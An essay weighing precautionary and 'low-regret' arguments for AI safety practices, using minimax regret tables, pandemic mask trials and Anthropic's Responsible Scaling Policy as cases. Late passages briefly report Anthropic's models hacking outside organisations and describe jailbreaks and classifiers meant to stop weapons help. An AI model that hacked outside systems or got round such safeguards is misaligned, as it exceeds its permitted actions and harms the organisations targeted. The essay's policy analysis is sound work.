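Kapoor and Narayanan have probably made the best-known case against precautionary AI policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they examine estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put this at 3% by 2100 and the median specialist forecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

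Astronomers can calculate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid strike from physics and the record of smaller impacts, but human extinction from AI has no precedent and nobody has a reliable theory of it. A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine someone who predicts everything perfectly except that he never gives a probability below 1%, so he greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. One common scoring method would need around a hundred million predictions to show he was worse than a perfect forecaster.

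Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such risk estimates. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions would make it worse. The reader added that governments should also want policies that would still help if the risk were high. This is a fair criticism. Kapoor and Narayanan's answer is that people who want to limit other people's freedom have to justify it, so they carry a heavier burden of proof.

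In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they turn this into a sliding scale. An intervention needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, if the burden falls on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An emergency presidential order banning a model's release in case criminals misused it would meet all three conditions. The Illinois audit law meets at most one or two, because the legislature passed it in the usual way and it doesn't stop anyone from releasing anything. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's own agents did the damage, so a rule about how OpenAI supervises them would put the burden on the company responsible.

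Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, which would hinder a terrorist whether or not AI helped him. Resilience also includes practices for AI developers. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among "no regret" policies, which they expect to help whatever happens to AI.

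So critics and defenders of precaution support many of the same rules. But nobody has shown that these rules are "no regret". Incident reporting makes sense whether AI turns out to be very dangerous or only a little dangerous, but it won't help in either case if nobody analyses the reports. Kapoor and Narayanan account for uncertainty about the danger but assume that the remedy works.

### Weak and strong precaution

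The precautionary principle has at least twenty definitions, some of which conflict. The best-known weak version comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This rules out one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't require any particular action, and almost nobody disagrees with it.

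In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains that strong versions of the precautionary principle aren't limited to serious or irreversible damage. They also reverse the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to do something that might be harmful first has to show that it is safe.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this kind of rule gives no direction, because it forbids "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". For example, if a developer releases an AI model that is very good at finding security holes in software, criminals may use it to break into hospitals' systems. If a regulator blocks the model, hospitals lose a tool that could have found the holes first. Giving it to a few trusted companies carries some of both risks. A rule against doing anything that might cause serious harm would forbid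 all three options. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks, usually those of the new technology and not those of the regulation.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong version as a rule that puts the burden of proof on companies. Under this rule, companies clearly have to research the risks of what they sell. The rule doesn't paralyse a regulator, who can refuse permission until the company has done that research. Among the eight practices, the strong version fits the safety case best, since a developer that writes one has to argue that its system is safe enough. It supports audits and culture programmes much less directly. It also doesn't fully answer Sunstein, because patients and hospitals may lose something while the regulator waits.

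Daniel Steel, the philosopher who described the extrapolator's circle, offers a more general reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He argues that precautions should be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

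Suppose a regulator acts on any conceivable route to a catastrophe, and so requires developers to let in embedded evaluators. One of the evaluators could conceivably be a spy who will steal a dangerous model, so the same rule also forbids the evaluators, and by Steel's test it can't justify them. The regulator could switch to a stricter rule that covers only dangers with some scientific support. The danger of models giving expert help with biological weapons might still qualify, given the test results that worried companies in 2025, while the danger of a spy among half a dozen vetted evaluators with limited access probably would not. The regulator could then require the evaluators without contradicting itself.

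I think Steel's reply succeeds against the charge of incoherence.

But it ranks precautions by cost, which helps only if each one would avert the harm, and nobody knows whether the eight practices would.

### Why a danger doesn't pick its remedy

The Rio Declaration's phrase "cost-effective measures" presupposes that someone knows which measures are effective. That was reasonable in the classic environmental cases. If scientists suspected that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments could ban them, and the ban would help if the suspicion was right. Evidence of the danger was therefore also evidence that removing its cause would help.

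The equivalent for a frontier developer would be not to train or release the model. Audits, reporting channels and culture programmes leave the suspected cause in place and are meant to control it. Justifying them also requires an argument that they work, which evidence about the danger cannot provide. Precaution therefore supports holding back a model that has crossed a capability threshold more directly than it supports any of the milder practices, although the milder ones are easier to accept.

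Transformer favours thresholds, which it calls "if-then commitments", for a similar reason. If the dangerous ability never appears, the rule requires little of companies beyond planning and regular tests, so people who disagree about the future of AI can agree on it. The newsletter argues that governments should make companies write such commitments and keep them, but that it would be premature to put particular ones into law. These commitments deal with uncertainty about when a danger will arrive, but it is still uncertain whether the safeguards they trigger would work. One proposed safeguard would let a developer release a model with expert knowledge of biological weapons only if determined people would reliably fail to get that knowledge out of it, and nobody can be sure of meeting that condition.

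The principle that a lack of proof about a danger is no reason to wait can't simply be extended to remedies, because it would then support every remedy equally, including useless ones. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, the disease was deadly and had no proven treatment, and doctors gave many patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that had blocked the virus in laboratory tests. The British RECOVERY trial then found that 27% of hospital patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who received the usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result ruled out any large benefit.

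Safety practices can also do harm. Hiscott (2025) worries in *Smokescreen* that if regulators lean on AI companies for guidance, the companies will gain more control over their own supervision and everyone else will wrongly believe things are under control. An audit could create the same false confidence if a clean report led a government to relax. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limiting advanced AI to a few companies would leave society dependent on those companies' defences and shut out many of the researchers who could find problems. Anyone who applies precaution to AI systems should apply it to these harms too.

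### Face masks in 2020

The early pandemic is also a good test of how far precaution can go. In April 2020 Covid-19 was spreading fast, there was no vaccine, and earlier trials of masks, mostly against flu and similar illnesses, had been inconclusive. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and four colleagues argued in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that governments should encourage the public to wear masks anyway. They invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that masks might reduce transmission substantially and that wearing them would have relatively little effect on social and economic life.

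Graham Martin, Esmée Hanna and Robert Dingwall replied in the same journal that the principle could equally support caution about masks, because a measure that a whole population adopts can have unintended effects. People might feel protected and stop keeping their distance, and masks can make life harder for deaf people who rely on lip-reading. Greenhalgh answered that her critics had little evidence for such harms.

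Both sides were applying precaution, one to the virus and the other to masks. Greenhalgh and her colleagues, who wanted to act at once, had the better case because the virus was killing thousands of people a day and masks are cheap and easy to take off. But the seriousness of the pandemic was not evidence of how well masks would work, or which ones would.

In a later trial in Denmark, researchers assigned about 6,000 people to two groups and advised only one of them to wear surgical masks outside the home. After a month, 1.8% of the mask group and 2.1% of the other group had caught the virus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data were compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase. The trial also measured only whether masks protect the wearer, while much of the case for masks in 2020 was that they protect other people.

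A much larger trial in Bangladesh could detect both effects because it assigned whole villages. Researchers promoted masks in some of 600 villages, which had about 340,000 adults in all, and raised the share of people who wore one properly from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic infections confirmed by a blood test were about 9% lower in those villages. The reduction was about 11% in villages given surgical masks, and there was no clear effect in villages given cloth ones. People in the mask villages also kept their distance slightly more often, so at least one harm that critics feared did not appear. But villagers knew whether they had received masks and reported their own symptoms, which may have affected a difference this small.

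In 2023 Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, combined the trials and found that promoting masks in the community probably made little or no difference to flu-like or covid-like illness. It estimated a 5% reduction, with a range from a 16% reduction to a 9% increase. After newspapers reported that masks don't work, Cochrane's editor-in-chief called that reading inaccurate, because many people in the trials hadn't worn the masks and the results were inconclusive. A Norwegian trial has since found respiratory symptoms in 8.9% of people asked to wear surgical masks in public and 12.2% of those not asked to, though participants reported their own symptoms.

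If the Bangladeshi result is right, masks did some good, but much less than many people hoped, and the type of mask mattered. Many governments recommended cloth masks in 2020, partly to save surgical ones for hospitals, so they may have chosen the less effective type for a sensible reason. They could not have learned how well each type worked by studying how dangerous the virus was.

Infections were so common that a trial could show within months whether masks reduced them. No similar trial can show whether audits prevent AI catastrophes, so anyone who requires audits as a precaution should decide before they begin which smaller failures to count instead.

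## What makes a practice low-regret?

When nobody knows how likely a practice is to work, governments and companies can still ask how bad it would be to choose wrongly. Medical panels do this informally when they give firm advice on weak evidence because they would feel little regret if the advice proved wrong. Decision theorists define the idea more exactly, calling a practice no-regret if it is worth having in every plausible world and low-regret if it has only small downsides should it prove useless. Some AI safety practices probably are low-regret, but people often apply the label without counting all the downsides or asking how hard the practice would be to drop.

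### Measures worth doing anyway

The idea of a low-regret practice comes from climate policy. In the early 1990s governments were unsure how much the planet would warm and didn't want to pay for large cuts in greenhouse gases, but some cuts looked almost free. According to *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy* (Parker and Blodgett 2008), a history written for Congress, the National Academy of Sciences thought in 1991 that the United States could cut or offset its emissions by 10% to 40% of their 1990 level at low cost or even at a profit. Better lighting, for example, reduces a factory's electricity bill whether or not the climate is changing.

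NAB, a climate advisory board in Vanuatu, defines no-regrets options as those whose other benefits, such as cheaper energy and cleaner local air, equal or exceed their cost to society. The definition leaves out the benefits of slowing climate change, so people who disagree about the climate can still agree on such a measure. By the same standard, the benefits of a no-regret practice at an AI developer would have to equal or exceed its cost even if it never prevented a catastrophe. Protecting servers from ordinary thieves probably meets this standard.

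The cost in that definition is the cost to society. A company can have good business reasons to refuse a no-regret measure if it would pay for the measure while other people got most of the benefit.

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defined a "low regrets policy" in the glossary of its Fifth Assessment Report as one that brings net benefits under the current climate and a range of future ones, which is close to what others call "no-regret." The looser sense of "low-regret," which allows a small loss in some futures, is more useful for safety practices. It covers things like fire extinguishers, which waste a little money if the building never catches fire.

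If a measure pays for itself, it is fair to ask why nobody has adopted it. In 1995 the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change reported that most countries had significant no-regrets opportunities, but that many attractive options were spreading slowly. It suggested reasons including a lack of capital or information, institutional obstacles, and real or imagined costs. An AI developer that has never adopted a supposedly no-regret practice may face a similar obstacle, or the practice may cost more than its supporters think.

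### Cheap, popular or already done

A practice's price doesn't determine how much regret it causes. The advice about babies' sleeping position was free and caused great regret, whereas spending millions on ordinary computer security can be no-regret if it saves a company more by preventing theft.

Popularity is an equally poor guide. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) considered the effectiveness of existing measures uncertain, so they surveyed 24 American experts to find the most promising ways to prevent AI catastrophes. A survey can show which measures experts expect to work, but all 24 could favour a measure that fails.

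People also tend to call a policy "no regrets" if they already wanted it. *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, used the term for removing government interventions that discourage cleaner technology. The group preferred this to the Kyoto Protocol's limits on emissions. Environmental groups would have applied the term to very different policies.

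A "no regrets" policy can add little to what is already under way. The first Bush administration's climate plan of December 1992 was mostly a "compendium" of measures that the government had already begun or planned, according to Parker and Blodgett, and officials expressly declined to recommend any more. They forecast that emissions would rise by 1.4% to 6% between 1990 and 2000, compared with 13% if they did nothing. Emissions rose by 14.3%. The Clinton administration then expanded the same largely voluntary approach and expected to bring emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, but by 1997 it was forecasting a 13% rise.

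Clinton's officials blamed unexpected economic growth and Congress's failure to fully fund the programmes. They may have been partly right, so these figures don't prove that the measures achieved nothing. But a government can't expect much extra benefit from relabelling what it is already doing, or from a law that requires only what developers already do.

In 1995 the IPCC said that the risk of serious damage, people's dislike of risk and the precautionary principle all gave governments reasons to go beyond no-regrets measures. A government that does so will sometimes pay for something useless, so it needs a way to compare the possible regrets.

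### Regret in three worlds

Regret is the gap between the result of the option chosen and the result of the option that would have been best in the world that came about. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 book from RAND, an American research institute, Lempert, Popper and Bankes give the formula, which they take from the statistician Leonard Savage:

regret of option *j* in future *f* = (best result that any option achieves in *f*) − (result of *j* in *f*)

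Suppose a government can do nothing, require a light safety practice such as a short incident form, or require a heavy one such as a detailed yearly inspection. There are three possibilities: the risk from AI is low, the risk is high and the practice works, or the risk is high and the practice fails. The table gives invented payoffs for each, after subtracting the cost of the practice, with regret in brackets.

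| Option | Low risk | High risk, practice works | High risk, practice fails | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 0 (40) | 0 (0) | 40 |
| Light practice | −1 (1) | 20 (20) | −1 (1) | 20 |
| Heavy practice | −15 (15) | 40 (0) | −15 (15) | 15 |

If the risk is low, the best choice is to do nothing, which has a payoff of 0. The light practice loses 1 and the heavy practice loses 15, so their regrets are 1 and 15. The regrets are the same if the risk is high and the practice fails. If the risk is high and the practice works, the best choice is the heavy practice, with a payoff of 40. The light practice gains 20, so its regret is 20, and doing nothing has a regret of 40.

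Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose maximum regret is smallest. Here that is the heavy practice, at 15.

The minimax rule counts both the regret of having acted for nothing and the regret of having done too little. People who call a practice low-regret usually count only the first. By that measure the light practice looks like the low-regret choice, since it loses only 1 when it is useless. Its problem is the regret of having done too little. A government that adopts only small, safe-looking practices could regret it badly if a stronger one would have worked.

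A more pessimistic rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A government following this rule would do nothing, because any practice that takes money or effort would leave it worse off than doing nothing if the practice failed.

Now suppose the heavy practice gives false assurance when it fails. The inspectors find nothing, so officials and managers drop other precautions, and the total loss from the failure is 40 instead of 15. The maximum regret of the heavy practice rises to 40, no better than doing nothing, and the light practice has the lowest maximum regret, at 20.

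Even modest harm from false assurance can change the result. The light practice has the lower maximum regret once the loss from a failure of the heavy one exceeds 20, which is only 5 more than in the original table. The light practice could mislead people too, but its maximum regret wouldn't change unless the loss from its own failure exceeded 20.

### From three worlds to thousands

Governments face far more than three possible worlds. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making for this situation, and Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts use a computer to generate a large and varied set of plausible futures. They calculate how each strategy does in each future and look for futures where a promising strategy does badly. They then change the strategy or try a new one,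 and search again. A strategy is robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and for people with different values.

People can analyze a practice without first agreeing on a forecast. For example, a company that thinks AI is fairly safe and a regulator that fears a catastrophe can test the same practice in both of the futures they have in mind. Afterward, they should also know which futures they have chosen not to worry about.

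Even the three-world example shows how this can help. If the light practice always brings half the benefit of the heavy one, the heavy practice is better only if its failure would do less harm than half the benefit it would bring by working. The two sides can then argue about how much harm false assurance would do, which is more manageable than arguing about how dangerous AI will be.

The example also shows the danger of leaving a future off the list. The heavy practice looked best only while the list contained no future with false assurance. Lempert, Popper and Bankes think it is better to include a few impossible futures than to miss an important one, since analysts can remove the impossible ones later.

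Mengesha recommends robust decision making for developers' safety frameworks. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests generating thousands of scenarios and looking for AI policies that do well in almost all of them.

This will be harder than in climate policy because the simulations require a model of how each strategy affects the outcome, and nobody has a tested model of how audits or incident reports affect accidents at AI developers. Someone could run ten thousand simulations with different values of *r*, but every value would be a guess. The simulations could show which guesses affect the results most, but not which are right.

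Analysts also need to know enough to rule some futures out. The RAND book gives examples of such knowledge, including the conservation of matter and the rule that national accounts must balance. If analysts allow every imaginable future, every strategy will fail in some of them, and the analysis won't favour any strategy. Specialists can rule out much less about AI than economists can about trade.

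### What it costs to get out

A practice is reversible if it is easy to drop once adopted. To drop one, a company may have to end contracts and retrain staff, and a government may have to repeal a law. Both may also worry that people will accuse them of caring less about safety.

Economists have long studied option value, the value of keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when the damage would be permanent. If people will learn more later about what the land is worth, they should be more reluctant to build today than their current best estimate suggests, because they can still build later but can't undo the damage. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory it can't resell gives up the chance to wait and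 see whether prices fall, so it should build only if the expected profit also covers the value of that chance.

Suppose the heavy practice's cost of 15 in the table is spread over ten years, at 1.5 a year. After the first year, the government learns whether the practice is useful and can drop it at an exit cost of 0.5. If the practice turns out to be useless, the government loses 2 instead of 15. The maximum regret falls from 15 to 2, though the practice is no more likely to work. If the exit cost were 12, the government would lose 13.5, so being able to drop the practice would save it only 1.5.

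But the government has to learn something in that first year, which is unlikely if the practice is meant to prevent rare catastrophes. If it learns nothing, it has no good reason to drop the practice, however easy that would be. Being able to drop a practice easily is most useful when the practice also produces early signs of success or failure, such as whether managers act on incident reports.

Analysts who use robust decision making call such signs signposts and decide in advance what they will do if one appears. Mengesha warns that these indicators need steady funding, careful data collection and specialist staff, and that without this support they turn into periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

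A government can also keep its options open by waiting. This works best when the information it needs will arrive anyway, as prices do for the company with the factory. A government that waits will learn more about AI's dangers, because models improve and incidents happen. But nobody will learn whether audits work at AI developers until some developers have audits, so a small trial may be more useful than a delay.

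Some practices need to be hard to abandon. A company sets a capability threshold partly to protect itself from temptation when a profitable model is ready. A threshold that managers can drop in an afternoon won't protect anyone for long. Anthropic has already loosened its own commitments. Lempert, Popper and Bankes cite the economist Thomas Schelling's account of the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who cannot swerve has an advantage. They also warn that decision-makers sometimes claim to be flexible when they are only putting off a hard choice.

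It matters who can abandon a practice. A threshold, for example, might work best if the developer can't abandon it alone but a regulator can change it when the evidence changes.

### Harm can be irreversible too

Waiting to adopt a practice may allow permanent harm that the practice would have prevented. Governments that considered only how hard a practice is to drop would overlook this risk and nearly always wait.

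Climate policymakers had this problem with power stations. In 1995 the IPCC pointed out that a country that cuts emissions too quickly may scrap working plants unnecessarily, while one that waits too long may have to cut even faster and scrap newer plants. The IPCC suggested a mixture of actions that governments would adjust as they learned more. It also expected cuts to be cheaper if countries switched to cleaner equipment when the old equipment wore out. Similarly, limiting what AI agents may do is probably cheaper when a developer is building a new system than when thousands of customers already depend on the old one.

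Some of the possible harms at AI developers can't be reversed. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, the developer can't get the copies back. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, publishing the weights is like building on wild land, and withholding them is like preserving it. Option value therefore favours caution about irreversible releases more clearly than it favours audits or culture programmes, which can themselves be hard to reverse. Withholding the weights also has drawbacks, since researchers who could have used the model will have to wait, and some of what they lose may also be permanent.

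Waiting to regulate also closes off some options. Wallsten (2026), in *AI Governance*, argues that the longer governments wait, the more AI governance will build on untested foundations, and the harder those will be to replace. In the meantime, companies will develop their own forms, software and habits, and a later law will have to work around them.

Several recent proposals try to allow for both problems. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the means to act early and scale up their interventions, and that they respond quickly when conditions change. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritise measures that avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and leave future leaders as many options as possible. Both proposals are reasonable,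 but a practice can do well on one problem and badly on the other. For example, a strict licensing system might prevent an irreversible leak but be almost impossible to repeal.

Requiring a useless practice and failing to require a needed one can differ in how long the mistake lasts and how soon anyone notices it. If a government requires a useless incident form, companies waste some time, and officials may see within a year or two that nobody reads the reports. But when a criminal steals a dangerous model because the government didn't require good security, noticing the mistake won't undo the theft. That is a strong reason to accept some useless forms, provided the security measures work.

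### Where the test can mislead

Minimax regret ignores probability. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the risk is high and the practice works. The heavy practice would then lose 9.5 on average and the light one would gain 1.1, but the heavy practice would still rank first in the original minimax table because its maximum regret is still 15.

If the government could estimate the chance, it would do best on average by choosing the heavy practice above about 41%, choosing the light one between about 5% and 41%, and doing nothing below 5%. An official may be confident that the chance is well below 41% even if, as defenders of minimax regret can reply, nobody knows the exact figure under deep uncertainty. It would be foolish to ignore that confidence. Lempert, Popper and Bankes acknowledge a related problem, that minimax regret can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and sometimes gives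 clearly unreasonable results.

They describe another problem that arises when groups use the rule. An opinion counts the same whether one person holds it or a hundred do. People can also change the result by misstating how likely they think a future is, so a lobbyist or campaigner has a reason to exaggerate.

The ranking can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the government could instead tell developers to assign the same staff to fixing ordinary product faults. This would gain 10 if the risk is low and lose 5 in either of the high-risk worlds. The best payoff in the low-risk world is now 10 instead of 0, so the regret of every other option there rises by 10. The maximum regret of the heavy practice becomes 25, so the light practice, at 20, now ranks above it. Fixing faults ranks last of the four options, with a maximum regret of 45.

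The new option arguably revealed a drawback of the heavy practice that was left out of the first table. That's a good reason to list realistic alternatives from the beginning. But whoever chooses the options has some control over which one wins.

It also matters whose regret is in the table. Lempert, Popper and Bankes note that entrepreneurs willing to risk a lot may care most about the few futures in which they could win a great deal. A developer racing competitors may most regret falling behind, while the public may most regret an accident. The same audit could therefore be high-regret for the company and low-regret for everyone else.

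The most common mistake is to leave out staff time and false assurance, which are usually the largest downsides. Many lists of "no-regret" AI policies do this, which makes almost any practice seem to have no downside when it fails. Kapoor and Narayanan's list may be right, but they would need to account for staff time and false assurance to show it.

### A reporting channel and a yearly audit

A protected internal reporting channel meets the low-regret standard fairly easily. If the risk from AI is low, employees can still use it to report fraud, data leaks and security holes, so it may be worth having. If the risk is high and the channel works, managers may hear about a dangerous model or a skipped test in time to act. If the channel fails, the company has wasted the time spent reading reports, answering the people who sent them and briefing the directors.

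A reporting channel has two hidden risks. Directors may take an empty inbox as proof that all is well, and, as with near-miss schemes, punishing one person for a report could ruin employees' trust. A company can easily close the channel, but its staff might not trust the next one. The practice is low-regret, and may even be no-regret, if somebody investigates when no reports come in and the company protects people who report. Adopting only this practice would still be a mistake if a stronger one would also have worked, for the same reason that the light practice did worse in the original table.

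The yearly audit that Illinois will require is closer to the heavy practice. If the risk is low, an auditor may still find weak security or poor internal controls, but developers will spend a lot of time and money on the audit. If the risk is high and the audit works, it could catch a company breaking its own safety rules before anyone gets hurt. If the audit doesn't work, the company will have a clean but possibly outdated report that regulators and customers may believe. Legislators would have to change the law to end the requirement, and by then auditing firms would have a financial interest in keeping it.

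So the audit isn't low-regret in the usual sense. A government could still reasonably require it if it thinks audits have a good chance of working, or if a serious failure would be permanent. Illinois legislators can also change the requirement before developers and auditors have organised their work around it, because the audits don't start until 2028.

The decision depends heavily on how people respond to a clean audit report. If officials and managers keep all their other precautions, an ineffective audit wastes little more than fees and staff time. If they start to rely on the report, the state may regret the audit more than it would have regretted a short incident form.

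## What do AI developers give up when they adopt an unproven practice?

Besides adding to salary costs, a safety practice takes staff time away from other safety work. For a yearly audit, someone has to collect documents and answer the auditor's questions, and the people who know the answers are often the ones who test models or fix security holes. The opportunity cost is the risk reduction that the same staff time and attention would have produced in their best other use. If an engineer works on the audit for a month instead of cutting test agents off from the internet, the opportunity cost is the accidents that her fix would have prevented. A practice that reduces risk slightly can therefore leave the company less safe if it displaces work that would have reduced risk more.

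### Thirty people out of 200

Suppose a developer's 200 safety staff lower the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a new practice would occupy 30 of them full time. If everyone contributes equally, those 30 account for 1.5 points, so the practice has to lower the risk by at least 1.5 points to be worth adopting. If it has an even chance of working, it has to lower the risk by 3 points when it works. If it has a one in ten chance, it has to lower the risk by 15 points, more than all 200 people achieve together.

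People rarely contribute equally, because managers usually give the first staff they hire the most urgent work. Suppose instead that risk reduction grows with the square root of the number of staff, so that four times as many people achieve only twice as much. Then 170 people would achieve about 9.2 of the 10 points, so losing 30 would reduce the total by about 0.8 points.

| Chance that the practice works | Points it must be worth if everyone contributes equally | Points it must be worth with diminishing returns |
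|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| One in two | 3 | 1.6 |
| One in ten | 15 | 7.8 |

Diminishing returns make a new practice easier to justify at a company with a large safety team. At a smaller company with 50 safety staff, the same formula gives a loss of about 1.8 points for the same 30 people, more than twice the loss at the larger company.

The lower figures apply only if the company drops its least valuable work, but a practice may need particular people. An auditor, for example, will want to talk to the head of security. If the 30 people were responsible for a third of the reduction, losing them would shrink it by 3.3 points. Some safety work also achieves little until it is nearly complete, so taking a few people off a project can waste everyone else's work on it.

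These figures are invented, and no developer could estimate the real ones with confidence. But the comparison doesn't depend much on how dangerous AI is, as long as the practice and the work it displaces address the same kinds of accident. If the danger is half as great as assumed, both will prevent half as much harm.

### What Anthropic got from its 2023 rules

Anthropic has said an unusual amount about the benefits and drawbacks of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, says the company published the first version in September 2023, before any other developer had such a policy. In that version, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

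Holden Karnofsky helped devise this approach in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, and led the rewrite that the company released on 24 February 2026. He published a long account of what had gone well and badly the same day. He works for the company and had pushed for the change for about a year, so he is not a neutral source. Much of what is known about the policy's effects inside Anthropic depends on his word, though some of it is criticism of rules he had promoted.

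Karnofsky's best example of success concerns jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards called ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that its models wouldn't help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky believes the models are harder to jailbreak on these topics than they would have been without the policy.

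Much of the difficulty was organisational. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and worked with outside companies that sell access to the models. Many of these people had other priorities, but a public rule with a senior official responsible for it gave them a reason to cooperate.

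In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also counts this as a success and says it met the standard "at reasonable costs". Whether that is true depends on what the same people could have done instead, and Karnofsky is quite unsure that the project deserved all the energy it got. Strong resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics may be worth less than moderate resistance on many. The size of the danger is also uncertain. Models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue that the risk is low, but a large laboratory trial hasn't shown that it is high. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

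### Model weights and ordinary security

ASL-3 also included a security standard, which led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its model weights from theft. One of the main measures was to limit how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a good bet but worries that the company invested too little in less glamorous improvements, many of which would have protected it against several kinds of attack.

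Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought the company had to stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met this easier standard without the limits on data. According to its public log of changes, Anthropic chose the easier reading on 14 May 2025, the month it activated the safeguards, by amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders.

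In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). This fits Karnofsky's worry, but it doesn't prove that the earlier priorities were wrong. Dario Amodei said AI tools were finding similar numbers across the industry, and the count doesn't show how many issues were serious.

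Anthropic's models have also hacked outside organisations, and the company told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained this. It later walked that letter back, according to a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin that appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi). The framework's main safeguards, against weapons jailbreaks and stolen weights, had little to do with this problem. That is easy to see afterwards, and a company that had spread its effort more widely might have missed the problem too.

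### The pressure to find a model safe

Thresholds can also deprive a company of honest information about its models. Anthropic's old policy would probably have required it to protect model weights against state-backed hackers once its models reached the next levels. Its leaders thought the models had a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve such security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security "currently not possible".

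Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore have done the company enormous damage. Karnofsky says he felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Such decisions were already becoming difficult. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was increasingly hard and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, about AI doubling the pace of progress.

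When a rule makes giving a warning very damaging for the people responsible for it, they may give it later or not at all. That would be a serious drawback in a practice meant to produce warnings. But the pressure to stay silent may also show that the rule was working, because a threshold that nobody minds crossing doesn't restrain anyone. An outside evaluator with less to lose could judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would keep the consequences in place and reduce the temptation to withhold a warning.

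A smaller case from 2024 shows a similar trade-off between keeping to a rule and gathering good evidence. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. The company finished one round three days late and said that the extra time had made the tests better. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't rush, though this also means a new ability could go unnoticed for longer.

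### Risk reduction per unit of business pain

Karnofsky concludes that a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible relative to the pain it causes the business. He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but he expects burdensome rules with modest benefits to divert the safety-minded employees who do much of the work, and to tempt others to follow the letter of the rule instead of its purpose. Such rules could also turn people against safety policies in general.

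Business pain differs from opportunity cost, however. Suppose a filter loses a company $50 million in sales and takes two engineers to run, while an audit loses no sales but occupies 30 safety staff. If they reduce risk equally, the audit may well cause less business pain, but the filter is much better for safety because it leaves 28 more people free for other safety work. Lost sales affect safety only indirectly, for example by shrinking the safety budget or making executives lose patience with the safety team.

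Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Those may have been real sacrifices, but some could have had a very low opportunity cost.

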